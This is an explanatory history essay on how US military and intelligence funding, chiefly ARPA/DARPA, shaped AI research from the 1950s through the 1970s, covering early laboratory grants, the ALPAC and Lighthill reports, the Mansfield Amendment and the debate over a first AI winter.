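# How military and intelligence funding shaped AI research, from the 1960s to today

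## Who paid for AI research, and how steering can be told from support

Artificial intelligence (AI) research tries to make machines do things that take intelligence in people, such as understanding language, learning and reasoning. According to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of federal support for computing, a Pentagon agency called the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) provided most of the United States' support for AI research from the 1960s through the 1990s. DARPA still funds AI research, as do the other defence agencies and the intelligence services.

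Historians disagree about what the money did to the field. Paul Edwards argued in his book *The Closed World* that AI, under the agency's influence, became part of an attempt to enclose the country in "an impenetrable bubble of high technology". Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, takes the opposite view in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM. He is inclined to see the founders of AI as "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a small part of a huge Cold War budget to their own obsessions. Philip Agre, who trained at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on such money, wrote that if the field was a servant of the military, it had "a wildly indulgent master". All three accept who paid, and the dispute is over whether the research would have looked different if someone else had.

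Part of the argument is about methods. In symbolic AI, programmers write down facts and rules, and the program applies the rules to reach conclusions. For example, it can work out that a robin has wings from "all birds have wings" and "a robin is a bird". Statistical methods start from data. A program that has counted the words in millions of sentences can estimate that "strong tea" is a more likely phrase than "powerful tea" without being given a rule about tea. A neural network also learns from data. It consists of many simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections until the network gives the right answers on a set of examples. Deep learning uses networks with many layers of these units.

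Military money funded both symbolic AI and neural networks in the 1950s. Haigh points out that the founders of the three leading early laboratories, at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie, all preferred the symbolic approach. But the Navy paid for the perceptron, the most important of the early neural networks, so the founders' preference doesn't show that the Pentagon shared it.

### The first grants

Private money funded the workshop that gave the field its name. In 1955 John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College, asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer of study. His co-applicants were Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955) conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The four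 applicants wanted to find out how to make machines use language, form concepts and improve themselves.

McCarthy requested $13,500 for two months, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. Robert Morison, the Rockefeller Foundation's director of biological and medical research, offered $7,500 for five weeks. The grant mainly covered the academics' summer salaries and expenses, while the firms paid their own staff. Morison also pushed the applicants to invite a wider range of people, and they rewrote the proposal to suit him. So even this small civilian grant gave the funder some influence over the work.

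Allen Newell and Herbert Simon came to Dartmouth in 1956 to report on work funded mainly by the Air Force. With the programmer J.C. Shaw, they had written the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. Many people regard it as the first successful AI program. Newell and Shaw worked at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that the Air Force had established shortly after the Second World War. Simon, a professor at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, consulted for RAND. The National Research Council found that the Air Force funded the project "almost entirely" through RAND. The Air Force had also paid for the computer, the Johnniac.

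The idea for the program had other sources. Simon studied how people make decisions, and Newell later stressed that their joint work reflected the agenda of Carnegie's business school, which was trying to bring quantitative social science into the training of managers. That agenda also had military backing, since the Navy and the Air Force, along with the Ford Foundation, supported the school heavily. The Air Force probably made the theorem prover possible without asking for one. Without RAND, Newell and Simon would have needed another large computer and another skilled programmer at a time when both were scarce.

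Other sciences also relied on military money. Haigh writes in his Communications of the ACM column that military agencies supplied about 80% of federal research and development money during the 1950s, and directly or indirectly funded most computing projects of the 1940s and 1950s. IBM earned more from custom military systems in the 1950s than from its standard computers. AI funding was small compared with the budgets for air defence and missile guidance.

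If the military paid for most federally funded science, as the 80% figure suggests, then its funding of an AI project is unsurprising and is poor evidence that officers meant to steer the field. But a researcher who disliked a military sponsor's priorities had few other sources of funding. Industry was an uncertain alternative. IBM had helped launch AI, but an internal report from about 1960 strongly recommended against broad support for it.

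### The agencies

The Office of Naval Research is the oldest of the funders relevant here. Congress established it in 1946 to support science useful to the Navy, much of it in universities. In the 1950s it helped pay for Simon's group at Carnegie and Minsky's early work at MIT. The Air Force and the Army have similar research offices.

The Pentagon created ARPA, the Advanced Research Projects Agency, in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first Sputnik satellite. The agency added "Defense" to its name in 1972 and dropped it for a few years in the 1990s, so ARPA and DARPA are the same body. It is not part of any armed service and runs no laboratories. Its Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), founded in 1962, turned AI from a handful of small projects into a large field, beginning with grants to a few favoured laboratories. In 2010 DARPA merged IPTO into the present Information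 Innovation Office.

The intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA is IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence set it up in 2006 and modelled it on DARPA. Most of the research it funds is unclassified and can be published. In April 2026, it announced five new AI-focused programmes (IARPA, 2026).

The main civilian alternative is the National Science Foundation (NSF). In the 1950s and 1960s it had no directorate for computer science. It helped universities acquire computing facilities but made few grants for computing research. The National Institutes of Health and NASA also funded some AI, mainly for medicine and space exploration.

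Defence still receives the largest share of federal research money. Sargent (2022), in *Department of Defense Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation (RDT&E)*, put that share at 41% in the 2022 fiscal year, or $65.7 billion out of $159.6 billion. It was nearly half until the White House recently changed what it counts as research, which explains part of the fall since the 1950s. Little of the total goes to universities. Even at DARPA, companies performed 62% of the work in 2020 and universities 18%, which still came to $668 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021).

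### From solicitation to award

A DARPA programme begins with one of the agency's about one hundred programme managers, who usually come from a university or a company and stay for three to five years. A manager with an idea may first test it with a small "seedling" grant. To win approval for a full programme, the manager answers a set of questions named after George Heilmeier, a former DARPA director. DARPA's *Commitment to Small Businesses* lists a version of them for outside applicants: what are you trying to do, how do people do it today, what is new in your approach, what difference would success make, how long will it take and how much will it cost? IARPA adopted the same questions.

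The manager then drafts a solicitation, a public call for proposals. DARPA (2023) instructs managers in its internal guide to state the programme's technical goals in the solicitation, with the measures and thresholds for success. Around the time the solicitation is published, the manager usually holds a "Proposers Day", where researchers can hear about the plan, ask questions and find partners. In many solicitations, the manager first asks for a short abstract and then tells each applicant whether a full proposal is worth writing.

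Federal rules require DARPA to judge full proposals on scientific merit, relevance to the agency's mission and realistic costs. The program manager picks the reviewers, who are all government staff, and normally reads every proposal as well. Outside experts may comment on the parts they know about. The manager then recommends awards based on the reviews and his or her "own independent judgment", and the head of the technical office checks the recommendations.

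An award may be a grant, a contract or a more flexible agreement. Continued funding then depends on meeting milestones the manager set in advance. A manager who thinks an approach is failing can, with the agreement of superiors, end the work and move the money elsewhere. The programme typically ends when the manager leaves.

NSF programme managers generally inherit existing programmes, must consult panels of fellow scientists and choose projects mainly by the panels' rankings, according to the Congressional Research Service. At DARPA, one person can frame the problem, choose the judges, recommend the winners and decide how to measure progress, an arrangement that would suit a funder that wanted to redirect a field. The procedure was even looser in the 1960s, when ARPA supported well-connected groups without formal competition.

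The agency's influence has limits, though. It forbids managers to replace an applicant's ideas with their own, so a typical solicitation specifies the problem and the test but leaves the method open. Researchers also influence the agency. Managers come from the research community, visit its workshops and often circulate a draft solicitation for comment before publishing it. A solicitation may therefore match what laboratories want to do because they helped to write it.

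A recent call shows both tendencies. DARPA's *Information Innovation Office (I2O) Office-Wide* (2025), open until 30 November 2026, invited proposals on "Transformative AI" and a few other broad themes. For AI, it asked for trustworthy systems, meaning ones that work competently, interact appropriately with people and behave ethically. It excluded work that would bring only gradual improvement, and work that applicants had already completed or found funding for. The last rule prevents DARPA from paying for old results, but a laboratory can still propose work it was already planning to do next.

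### Basic and applied research

The Pentagon sorts its research budget by type of work. Category 6.1, basic research, covers study "without specific applications towards processes or products in mind", in the definition Sargent reproduces. Category 6.2, applied research, covers study of how to meet "a recognized and specific need". Category 6.3 pays for components and prototypes that the military can test in the field.

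A study of how programs might represent knowledge could count as basic research (6.1), an attempt to make them read intercepted messages as applied research (6.2), and a test version for analysts as advanced technology development (6.3). Even the basic category includes only fields that bear on long-term national security. DARPA spends most of its money on the other two categories. In 2021, applied research took 39% of its budget and advanced technology development 44%, while basic research took 15%, up from 3% in 1996.

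These labels help trace a funder's intentions over time. They are less useful as a measure of academic freedom, because they show what the money was for but not how closely anyone supervised the work. A manager with an applied budget may leave a laboratory alone for years, and a grant for basic research may be restricted to a narrow topic.

### Steering and selection

A funder's goals can match the research it pays for in two ways. In *steering*, the funder's goals lead researchers to take up different problems, tests or methods than they otherwise would have. In *selection*, the funder backs work that researchers were already doing or were about to do. Selection can speed up the work and matter a great deal to those who get the money, but it does not by itself change the field's direction.

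It is hard to tell steering from support using only a list of grants. Suppose a country has 200 AI laboratories, 40 of which work on reading handwriting, and a defence agency funds 30 laboratories through a new handwriting programme. If all 30 came from the original 40, the country still has 40 handwriting laboratories and the agency has steered nobody. If 20 came from the original group and the other 10 gave up work on speech to join, the country now has 50 and the agency has steered 10. In both cases, the list shows 30 laboratories working on handwriting, which can look like strong influence even if the agency steered none of them.

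Comparing the field before and after the programme would settle that case, but it can fail in others. Imagine that all 30 came from the original 40, and that 15 of them would have run out of money and dropped the subject without the agency's support. The count stays at 40 and no laboratory changes its topic, but without the programme the count would have fallen to 25, so the agency did alter what the field worked on. The comparison can also show an increase that the programme did not cause. If cheap scanners arrived in the same year as the programme, the number of handwriting laboratories might have risen anyway.

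To tell whether a funder steered research or supported it, one needs to know what the funder wanted, what it paid for, what the field adopted and what would probably have happened without the money.

Solicitations and budget requests are the usual evidence of what a funder wanted, but they can mislead. An official who has to defend a grant before Congress will stress its military uses, while the professor who receives it may describe the same project to colleagues as pure science. Contracts are more reliable evidence of what the money bought. Often it paid for things a laboratory could use for many purposes, such as a computer or graduate students' salaries.

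Adoption means that researchers took up a programme's problem, or its way of scoring results, without being paid to do so. If laboratories outside the programme did this and continued after it ended, the funder had influenced more than its own contractors. Those laboratories might still have arrived at the same problem or scoring method on their own.

The hardest part is judging the *counterfactual*, what would have happened without the funding, because nobody can observe it. Historians instead look at what the same people worked on before the grant, what they did when an agency withdrew its money, or how the subject fared in countries where someone else was paying. Economists have tried to estimate the counterfactual more formally, using statistics on large numbers of grants. For a single programme, the answer usually remains a judgement of probability, which is stronger when several of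 these comparisons support the same conclusion.

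## ARPA's grants to the first AI laboratories, 1962–1973

IPTO grew out of a plan to improve command and control, the systems through which commanders receive information and direct their forces. In June 1961 the Kennedy administration's Pentagon gave ARPA the task, and ARPA commissioned a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that advises the Pentagon. *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO* (Kita, 2003) reports that the study group took automated command as the long-term goal but warned that people often overestimated what computers could do at the time. The group listed pattern perception, problem solving, learning and decision making among the promising areas for research, so the Pentagon had a documented interest in the subject matter of AI a year before IPTO had a director.

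J.C.R. Licklider took that job in October 1962. He was a psychologist who had worked on air defence at MIT and then built a computing group at the consulting firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN). His main interest was interactive computing, in which a person sits at a console and the machine responds at once. Most users at the time relied on batch processing, handing in a program and coming back later for the results. In Aspray and Norberg's *J. C. R. Licklider Interview* (1988), he recalled arguing that nobody could direct a battle if they had to stop and write a program in the middle of it. He also recalled that officials in the Secretary of Defense's office thought he was running a command and control office. Whenever he could, he got them to call it interactive computing.

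### How the office gave out money

Licklider remembered a budget of about $14 million, with $7 million to $9 million going to a single contract with the System Development Corporation, a spin-off from RAND. He thought the computing money could support about ten laboratories and that at least one should get well over $1 million. He put the minimum at $300,000, enough for a laboratory to buy a computer and pay people to run it. Because he didn't expect to stay long, he wanted three-year funding and quick commitments that a successor could not easily undo.

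Licklider ran the office with a secretary and, after some months, one colonel. So small a staff was enough because ARPA only issued orders, which bodies such as the Office of Naval Research turned into contracts. Those bodies also collected the progress reports. Licklider believed that one project had gone from concept to contract in two weeks.

ARPA made no public call for proposals. *A Note on the Changing Faces of (D)ARPA* (Gilliam, 2025) quotes the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, who describe how an official would phone a researcher and ask whether they wanted to do a project. A researcher who agreed then sent in a proposal that was "essentially approved before it came through the door".

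Edward Feigenbaum was a young assistant professor at Berkeley and a former student of Herbert Simon when Licklider visited and suggested that he set up an AI project. In the Charles Babbage Institute's *An Interview with Edward Feigenbaum* (1989), he guessed that Simon and Allen Newell had supplied his name. His proposals were short statements of what he thought was important and roughly how he would pursue it. IPTO's directors might suggest changes to help a proposal through ARPA's front office, but the researchers alone decided the technical content. He could switch problems halfway through the year if he decided another mattered more. When he moved to Stanford in January 1965, the funding moved with him.

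Thomas Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that ARPA asked for no commitment to specific deliverables. Licklider remembered it slightly differently. He recalled insisting on milestones and practically writing some proposals himself because the researchers could not see why milestones were needed. As he put it, "Don't ask why you have to have milestones." He knew what the Pentagon expected of a proposal, and the milestones seem to have been included mainly to meet those expectations. Feigenbaum, at any rate, remembered milestones and deliverables as a burden of later decades.

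The largest early grant went to MIT for Project MAC, which began in 1963. Its main purpose was to develop time-sharing, a way for one computer to serve many people at once by switching rapidly between them. Licklider let MIT decide which research groups would take part and what most of them would do, but he insisted on certain subjects, including time-sharing, graphics and AI. According to the National Research Council, Project MAC received $2.3 million a year and spent roughly a third of it on AI, with few specific objectives.

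That third came to more than $750,000 a year. When John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky started MIT's AI project in 1957, they had asked for a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine. In return, they agreed to help supervise six graduate students. National Science Foundation grants were much smaller than ARPA's. Feigenbaum put a typical NSF grant of the 1960s at $25,000 to $35,000, enough for a single small project.

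Kita found that three other groups among the first nine that IPTO funded also received money for AI: Newell's at Carnegie, McCarthy's at Stanford (where he had moved in 1962), and one at the System Development Corporation. All four groups were also working on time-sharing.

Ivan Sutherland, who succeeded Licklider in 1964, was best known for a program that let people draw on a computer screen, and he made graphics a priority. He also backed McCarthy's plan for a large AI laboratory, and in 1965 IPTO raised Stanford's allocation, which paid for better computers and five major team projects in AI. Robert Taylor, director from 1966, concentrated on connecting the laboratories' computers, the project that became the Arpanet. Both men maintained the funding for AI at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie. From 1966 the Stanford Research Institute was a fourth centre, where a team built the robot Shakey.

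### Licklider's case for AI

Licklider set out his official reasons in a 1964 paper, "Artificial Intelligence, Military Intelligence, and Command and Control". According to the National Research Council, he argued that AI was a key to advanced command and control systems. Kita disputes this reading. In her account, he carefully avoided promising that AI would automate command, and claimed only that AI researchers were dealing with "some of the problems that are basic in command and control" and that their tools might be useful for processing military information.

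Kita's reading fits better with what Licklider had written earlier. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own until 1980. Until then, Licklider argued, the main advances would come from people and computers working together. If he still believed this in 1963, he was funding AI research that he expected to have no direct military use for more than fifteen years.

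He had other reasons to support AI. It fitted his plans for interactive computing, Kita argues, since it might make machines easier to communicate with. He also wanted to help particular people. In a 1961 draft report for the Air Force's scientific advisers, he had recommended funding AI partly because "intelligent and dedicated young research workers" were eager to do it. Kita takes him to mean Minsky, McCarthy and others who had worked with him at BBN.

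The laboratories spent the money on general problems. Some researchers wrote programs that proved theorems. Others worked on heuristic search, in which a program uses rules of thumb to decide which possibilities are worth examining. Chess was a favourite test, because no computer can follow every possible line of play to the end of the game. Richard Greenblatt of Project MAC wrote a chess program called Mac Hack VI that beat a ranked player in a tournament, according to Defense Media Network. The laboratories also tried to get computers to understand English, recognise patterns and coordinate a mechanical hand with a camera.

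Much of this work used LISP, a programming language McCarthy had developed at MIT in the late 1950s. LISP stores information as lists of symbols, so it suited logical formulas and sentences better than the languages of the time that were designed for numerical work. A LISP program is itself a list, so one program can examine or change another.

These problems are only loosely connected to military command. A general, like a chess program, has too many options to examine them all. A connection this loose could justify almost any AI project, so it does little to explain why ARPA paid for these ones.

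### What the grants changed

ARPA's funding most visibly affected which universities led the field. Haigh writes that ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, and that most of the money went to MIT and Stanford. Carnegie received less at first but had substantial ARPA funding by the 1970s. AI at Carnegie had started in the business school, and with ARPA's support it moved into what became a separate computer science department. Newell wrote in 1984 that such an effort had not been "in our wildest imaginings".

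The grants also determined who had computers. When Feigenbaum arrived at Stanford, McCarthy's laboratory was about to get a PDP-6, a large time-sharing machine, so Feigenbaum's small group did not have to worry about computer time. He thought that NSF-sized grants could support theoretical work with pencil and paper but were far too small for big experimental systems. For this reason, ARPA's money probably led the field towards large programs without officials having to ask for them.

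Those computers, and the money for salaries, attracted students, and enrolments grew rapidly at each of the AI centres during the first decade of ARPA funding. One Stanford graduate, Cordell Green, later managed AI funding at ARPA before returning to the university. The founders remained influential after 1973. The field's main international conference in 1977 had nearly 1,000 registrants. Minsky, McCarthy, Simon and three researchers trained by Simon or his students gave six of its nine invited papers.

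Computer science departments that got none of the large grants complained that ARPA had unfairly overlooked them. Feigenbaum, who benefited, thought ARPA cared about excellence, but he acknowledged that outsiders saw an "in" group of students of people such as Newell, Simon and Minsky.

The groups at Carnegie and MIT already had other military money, so AI research would probably have continued without ARPA, though on a much smaller scale. The Office of Naval Research was willing to fund AI, but Licklider recalled that most other agencies were afraid to because they could not have defended it. ARPA may also have crowded out some other sources of funding, since Licklider admitted that people used its budget to argue that the Office of Naval Research needed no more money for computing. Feigenbaum never applied to the Office of Naval Research because its grants were too small.

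### Whether command and control shaped the research

Paul Edwards argues in *The Closed World* that military concerns with command and control fundamentally shaped Licklider's vision of interactive computing, and that AI became part of the same project. According to the publisher's description on SlugBooks, he also argues that military projects helped make the computer a central metaphor in psychology. Once scientists described both minds and machines as information processors, it became easier to treat people as components of large technical systems.

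Haigh summarises two related arguments by later writers. Jonnie Penn objects to the popular label "good old-fashioned AI" for symbolic work because it makes a military legacy sound apolitical. Yarden Katz argues that the field's changing techniques distract from its consistent service to militarism, American imperialism and capitalism.

Haigh thinks the founders were pursuing their own interests, partly because of what they were like. Minsky reportedly said that Defense Department money was less intellectually corrosive than money from the Commerce or Education departments would have been. McCarthy, who was raised as a communist, visited the Soviet Union five times in the 1960s. Haigh also cites Agre, who remembered the military as an indulgent master.

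Some of these claims are compatible. Katz could be right about whom AI served even if every researcher chose his own topic, because a sponsor can use research it did not shape. Edwards and Haigh disagree more directly. Edwards's account is more plausible if the laboratories took up new problems to suit ARPA, or if AI researchers with civilian sponsors worked in a recognisably different way. Evidence that the research changed little when ARPA's money arrived, and that the money paid for things no commander wanted, would support Haigh.

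Haigh has the better case on the choice of topics. Newell and Simon's theorem prover dates from 1956 and their General Problem Solver, a program for solving many kinds of puzzle by rules of thumb, from 1957. LISP and the early work on chess also came before IPTO. ARPA selected existing work and paid the same people to do more of it. But comparing research before and after IPTO cannot show what AI would have looked like without any military sponsor, because the Air Force and the Navy were already paying for much of the earlier research.

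Feigenbaum's laboratory is a partial test of whether military funding determined the kind of AI that researchers pursued. Its best-known early program, DENDRAL, worked out the structure of organic molecules from chemical measurements. NASA supplied an initial grant and ARPA took up the funding, but over the years the National Institutes of Health gave the laboratory more than ARPA did. Despite this civilian money, DENDRAL and its medical successors applied written rules to symbols, like most of the work that ARPA funded. The health money was for AI in medicine and biology, whereas ARPA accepted a chemistry program as defence research. The laboratory's approach might still have owed something to military money, because Feigenbaum had trained under Simon, whose research had military funding.

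Edwards's argument is better supported in the case of Licklider himself. Licklider's 1957 paper "The Truly SAGE System" played on the name of the Air Force's computerised air defence network. Kita shows that the paper used the network's linked computers and display consoles as the model for a system to help scientists and engineers think. The Air Force also sponsored his 1960 paper on people and computers working together. His vision therefore did grow out of air defence, although he wanted to apply it much more widely.

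Licklider was also willing to impose time-sharing on people. He disliked the System Development Corporation's batch processing and got the company to turn its machine into a time-sharing system. Douglas Engelbart of the Stanford Research Institute wanted his own computer to study how people could work with one. Licklider told him to connect a display to the company's machine in Santa Monica instead, and Engelbart later described the first year as very unproductive. In both cases, Licklider clearly steered the work. There is no comparable story about the AI groups, whose leaders already wanted time-sharing. McCarthy had been one of its first advocates.

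Much of the evidence for the laboratories' freedom comes from people who had received or handed out the money, and they had reason to remember it fondly. But the way the researchers responded to pressure supports their account. After Lawrence Roberts became director of IPTO in 1969, he set up a formal AI programme, and the office began to demand more reports and more tangible results. In about 1970 ARPA's director, Stephen Lukasik, asked what AI had done for him lately. Feigenbaum and others replied with a long document defending the whole field, from the study of human thought to computer vision. Feigenbaum recalled that Lukasik was persuaded by DENDRAL, a program for chemists rather than a military application.

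### Why symbolic AI came first

The founders of the leading laboratories all favoured symbolic methods, but there is little evidence that ARPA did. The 1961 study recommended research on learning and pattern perception, subjects that neural network researchers could have claimed as their own, and IPTO's early programme included pattern recognition.

Licklider was not hostile to neural networks either. He had criticised a draft of *The Organization of Behavior*, the 1949 book in which the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that learning strengthens the connections between nerve cells. Licklider's 1952 talk on the theory inspired Nathaniel Rochester's group at IBM to simulate such a network on a computer. Licklider also had long-standing ties with the people he funded. Minsky had attended his seminar at Harvard in the late 1940s, and both Minsky and McCarthy had been consultants at BBN.

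Symbolic AI probably did well because the people Licklider trusted believed in it. Minsky had written his 1954 dissertation on neural networks, but he had turned to heuristic programs before ARPA's money arrived. Personal trust can shape a field when one office controls most of the funding. ARPA gave a few advocates of symbolic AI the best computers and a large share of the students, and researchers who preferred other methods had to compete with them.

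## When military money was withdrawn, 1966–1980

Funding cuts offer a rough test of whether funders steered research. Researchers who took up a problem mainly because an agency was paying for it should drop it when the money stops, while those who would have chosen it anyway should look for another sponsor. The test is rough because agencies tend to cut subjects that are going badly, which researchers might have been about to leave anyway.

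### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

From the 1950s the armed services and the CIA paid American laboratories to work on machine translation, mainly so that analysts and scientists could read Russian technical papers in English. In 1963 the Defense Department, the CIA and the NSF asked the National Academy of Sciences for a committee to advise them on this work. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, first met in April 1964. Hutchins (1996) notes in *ALPAC* that two of its members had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned.

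ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) put federal spending on machine translation and related work at about $20 million over ten years, of which the Defense Department had paid $11.9 million. The committee thought an agency could justify such spending either as research on a hard problem broadly relevant to its mission, or as work likely to save money or meet an operational need. It decided the sponsors' aims had been mainly practical, so it judged the work by its practical results.

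John Carroll, a psychologist on the committee, compared three human and three machine translations of passages from a Russian book. Eighteen Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian each rated the intelligibility of 144 sentences on a scale from 1 to 9. The human translations averaged between 7.36 and 8.30, and the machine translations between 4.73 and 5.72. A score of 5 meant a reader could grasp the general idea only after considerable study. The committee also cited a reading test on physics papers, in which readers of unedited machine translations were 21% slower and scored 29% lower on comprehension than readers of human translations.

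Editors could correct the machine's output, but this eliminated the savings. The Air Force's translation centre spent about $36 per thousand Russian words on edited machine translation, before overheads, while outside translators charged it $33 with overheads included. Human translators weren't scarce either, and the committee wrote that "there is no emergency in the field of translation." One government service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month.

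The ALPAC report recommended that agencies fund better tools for human translators and support computational linguistics, the study of language with the help of computers, as a science. Pierce suggested that the NSF spend $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics at four or five centres. Harvey Brooks, who chaired the Academy's science policy committee, explained in a covering letter that he had asked Pierce for this statement because he feared that agencies reading the report by itself would stop funding computational linguistics as well as machine translation.

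### What happened to translation research

The NSF told the holders of its machine translation grants that it would not renew them, according to *Mechanical Translation* (Roberts and Zarechnak, 1974). Hood Roberts had been ALPAC's executive secretary. In 1964 the NSF alone had supported nine projects, but by the autumn of 1970 the whole federal government was supporting five. Slocum (1985), in *A Survey of Machine Translation*, counted three in 1973 and none by late 1975. In a second article, Slocum (1985) wrote that spending on long-term research in computational linguistics also fell after the report, as Brooks had feared, although the committee had asked for more.

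The decline had started before ALPAC reported. Nelson (1967), a reporter for the journal Science, wrote that the sponsors had been losing confidence and reducing their funding for four or five years. Projects at Harvard and two other universities had closed by 1964, and Georgetown University's project, one of the oldest, had received no funding after 1963. ALPAC's figures show a less steady fall. Air Force spending dropped from $1.5 million in 1959 to $561,000 in 1962, jumped to $2 million in 1964 and fell to $680,000 the next year. These totals may not reflect research spending, though, because Hutchins believes much of the Air Force's money went into computer equipment.

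Researchers could reasonably have given up on machine translation even without the funding cut. Programs of the time had no good way to choose between the possible meanings of a sentence such as "I saw a man in the park with a telescope." The linguist Rudolph Troike thought the cut was well timed. In *The Future of MT* (1976), he argued that the existing projects had largely exhausted what the computers and linguistics of the day could offer.

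But researchers in other countries faced the same difficulty, and many continued. A group started in Grenoble, France, in 1961 used its system to translate 400,000 words of Russian mathematics and physics into French between 1967 and 1971. In Canada, two universities began work on translating English into French in 1965, one of them with parliamentary proceedings in mind. Some foreign governments did cut their support after ALPAC, which surprised Roberts and Zarechnak, who thought its conclusions applied only to English-speaking countries. The United States published most of its science in English, so it needed translation less than France or Canada did. American laboratories therefore left the subject partly because of their sponsors' needs and decisions, not only because of the technical obstacle.

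The sponsors also affected which languages researchers worked on. Most of the early American projects translated from Russian. In 1970, during the Vietnam War, one of the five remaining federal projects translated English into Vietnamese.

Some agencies kept using machine translation after they stopped paying for research on it. Scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used Georgetown's program until at least 1979 because they found quick, poor translations more useful than good ones that came late. The Air Force replaced its system in 1970 with one from a private company.

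Machine translation lost its standing in American universities. The main professional society dropped "Machine Translation" from its name in 1968, when it became the Association for Computational Linguistics (Church and Liberman, *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, 2021). When Jonathan Slocum took charge of the University of Texas translation project in January 1979, he was well trained in language processing but knew "virtually nothing" about machine translation, he recalls in *Later Years*. The project had stopped in 1975 and resumed with money from the German company Siemens. DARPA did not return to machine translation until about two decades after the ALPAC report.

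The cut changed the topics of fewer researchers than these figures suggest, because many of them had not been working on translation. Roberts and Zarechnak recalled that it was once fashionable among linguists to claim that almost any research would help machine translation, because the claim made funding more likely. One such project had a dictionary of 25 punched cards. Troike also complained that much of the translation money had gone to theory. These linguists had been funded for work misleadingly labelled as translation, and their interests stayed the same when the funding ended.

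### The Mansfield Amendment and DARPA's new demands

Congress, by contrast, restricted military research in general rather than AI in particular. During the Vietnam War, many Americans worried that the military dominated academic science. In November 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment as part of the annual defence authorisation. According to the National Research Council, the amendment limited the Pentagon to basic research of "direct and apparent" use to a specific military function. Thomas Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that a further law in 1973 explicitly prohibited ARPA from funding work not directly related to military needs. The Pentagon handed several of its basic research programmes in computer science to the NSF, so some researchers who lost military funding received civilian funding instead.

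Lawrence Roberts set up a formal AI programme at IPTO, which gave AI its own line in the office's budget. Licklider had funded much of the research inside larger projects such as Project MAC, where few outsiders would notice a chess program. Once AI had a separate line, Roberts had to defend it to the Pentagon, the White House and Congress, and some members of Congress objected to research on chess and checkers. After the Mansfield Amendment, he and his successors had to show that each AI project had an immediate military use.

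The National Research Council found that funding for Carnegie, MIT and Stanford "did not cease or even diminish much". However, researchers there felt constrained by the new demands for reports and results.

George Heilmeier, a former research manager at the electronics company RCA, became DARPA's director in the mid-1970s, and under him the agency pressed harder for military relevance. The sociologist James Fleck described the new policy as support for "mission-oriented direct research, rather than basic undirected research". The questions that DARPA later named after Heilmeier illustrate the effect on applicants. A researcher who has to answer them in advance has much less freedom than Edward Feigenbaum had in the 1960s, when he could switch problems halfway through a year.

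Researchers could have responded by changing their work, or by changing only how they described it, as the linguists who claimed to be helping machine translation had done. But DARPA also moved money out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute in particular. In 1976 it ended a five-year speech programme without funding the planned successor.

The general turn towards practical uses of AI also had other causes. Some of the founders' students were already looking for real problems to solve. In 1972 a Stanford group began MYCIN, a program that helped doctors diagnose blood infections by applying rules taken from specialists. It grew out of DENDRAL, at a laboratory that had civilian funding for medical work. MYCIN did not need a military justification, so the new laws explain it poorly.

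### The Lighthill report

In Britain, the cut came from a civilian funder, the Science Research Council. The council commissioned a survey of AI from Sir James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician at Cambridge with no expertise in the field. Haigh writes that the council specifically intended the survey to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the country's most important centre for AI.

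In his 1973 report, Lighthill approved of practical automation for industry and of computer models that helped scientists study the brain. He opposed the attempt to join them in a new science of machine intelligence, and was especially harsh about robotics, where researchers most obviously hoped to combine the two. He thought the successes AI researchers claimed really came from more traditional disciplines. Popular histories of AI commonly blame the report for a collapse of British funding.

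The influence of Lighthill's report in the United States is disputed. According to the National Research Council, it led the Pentagon to set up a panel, the American Study Group, which included some leading AI researchers. The panel raised some of the same doubts and informed Heilmeier, then a senior official in defence research. Fleck thought that the two reviews together led DARPA to move money out of robotics. Saul Amarel, an American AI researcher, disagreed and said of the report that "it didn't affect this country".

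The dates suggest that Lighthill's British report had limited influence on American policy. Congress had passed the Mansfield Amendment four years before the report, and ARPA was already pressing AI researchers for results. The report probably gave American officials an argument for their existing policy. It may also have influenced where they cut, since Lighthill had singled out robotics and DARPA then moved money away from it.

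### Whether there was a first AI winter

Many accounts treat these events as the start of a "first AI winter", a period of low funding and low interest that supposedly lasted from 1974 to 1980. Haigh tested the idea with membership figures from SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists. SIGART's membership about doubled between 1969 and 1973, to 1,241, and reached 3,500 by mid-1978. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, when one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART.

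Haigh also found that use of the phrase "artificial intelligence" in a large collection of English texts grew steadily through the 1970s. It had stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, when ARPA's money was most freely available and AI was supposedly in a golden age.

Those who believe there was an AI winter can reply that the few rich laboratories did suffer, and Haigh accepts that they may have. Any slowdown at DARPA would have hit them hardest, and their graduates were the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs. The story of a winter may therefore describe the experience of a small group whose members later wrote much of the field's history. Even for them, "winter" is a strong word if funding for Carnegie, MIT and Stanford barely fell, though it fits the robotics group at the Stanford Research Institute better.

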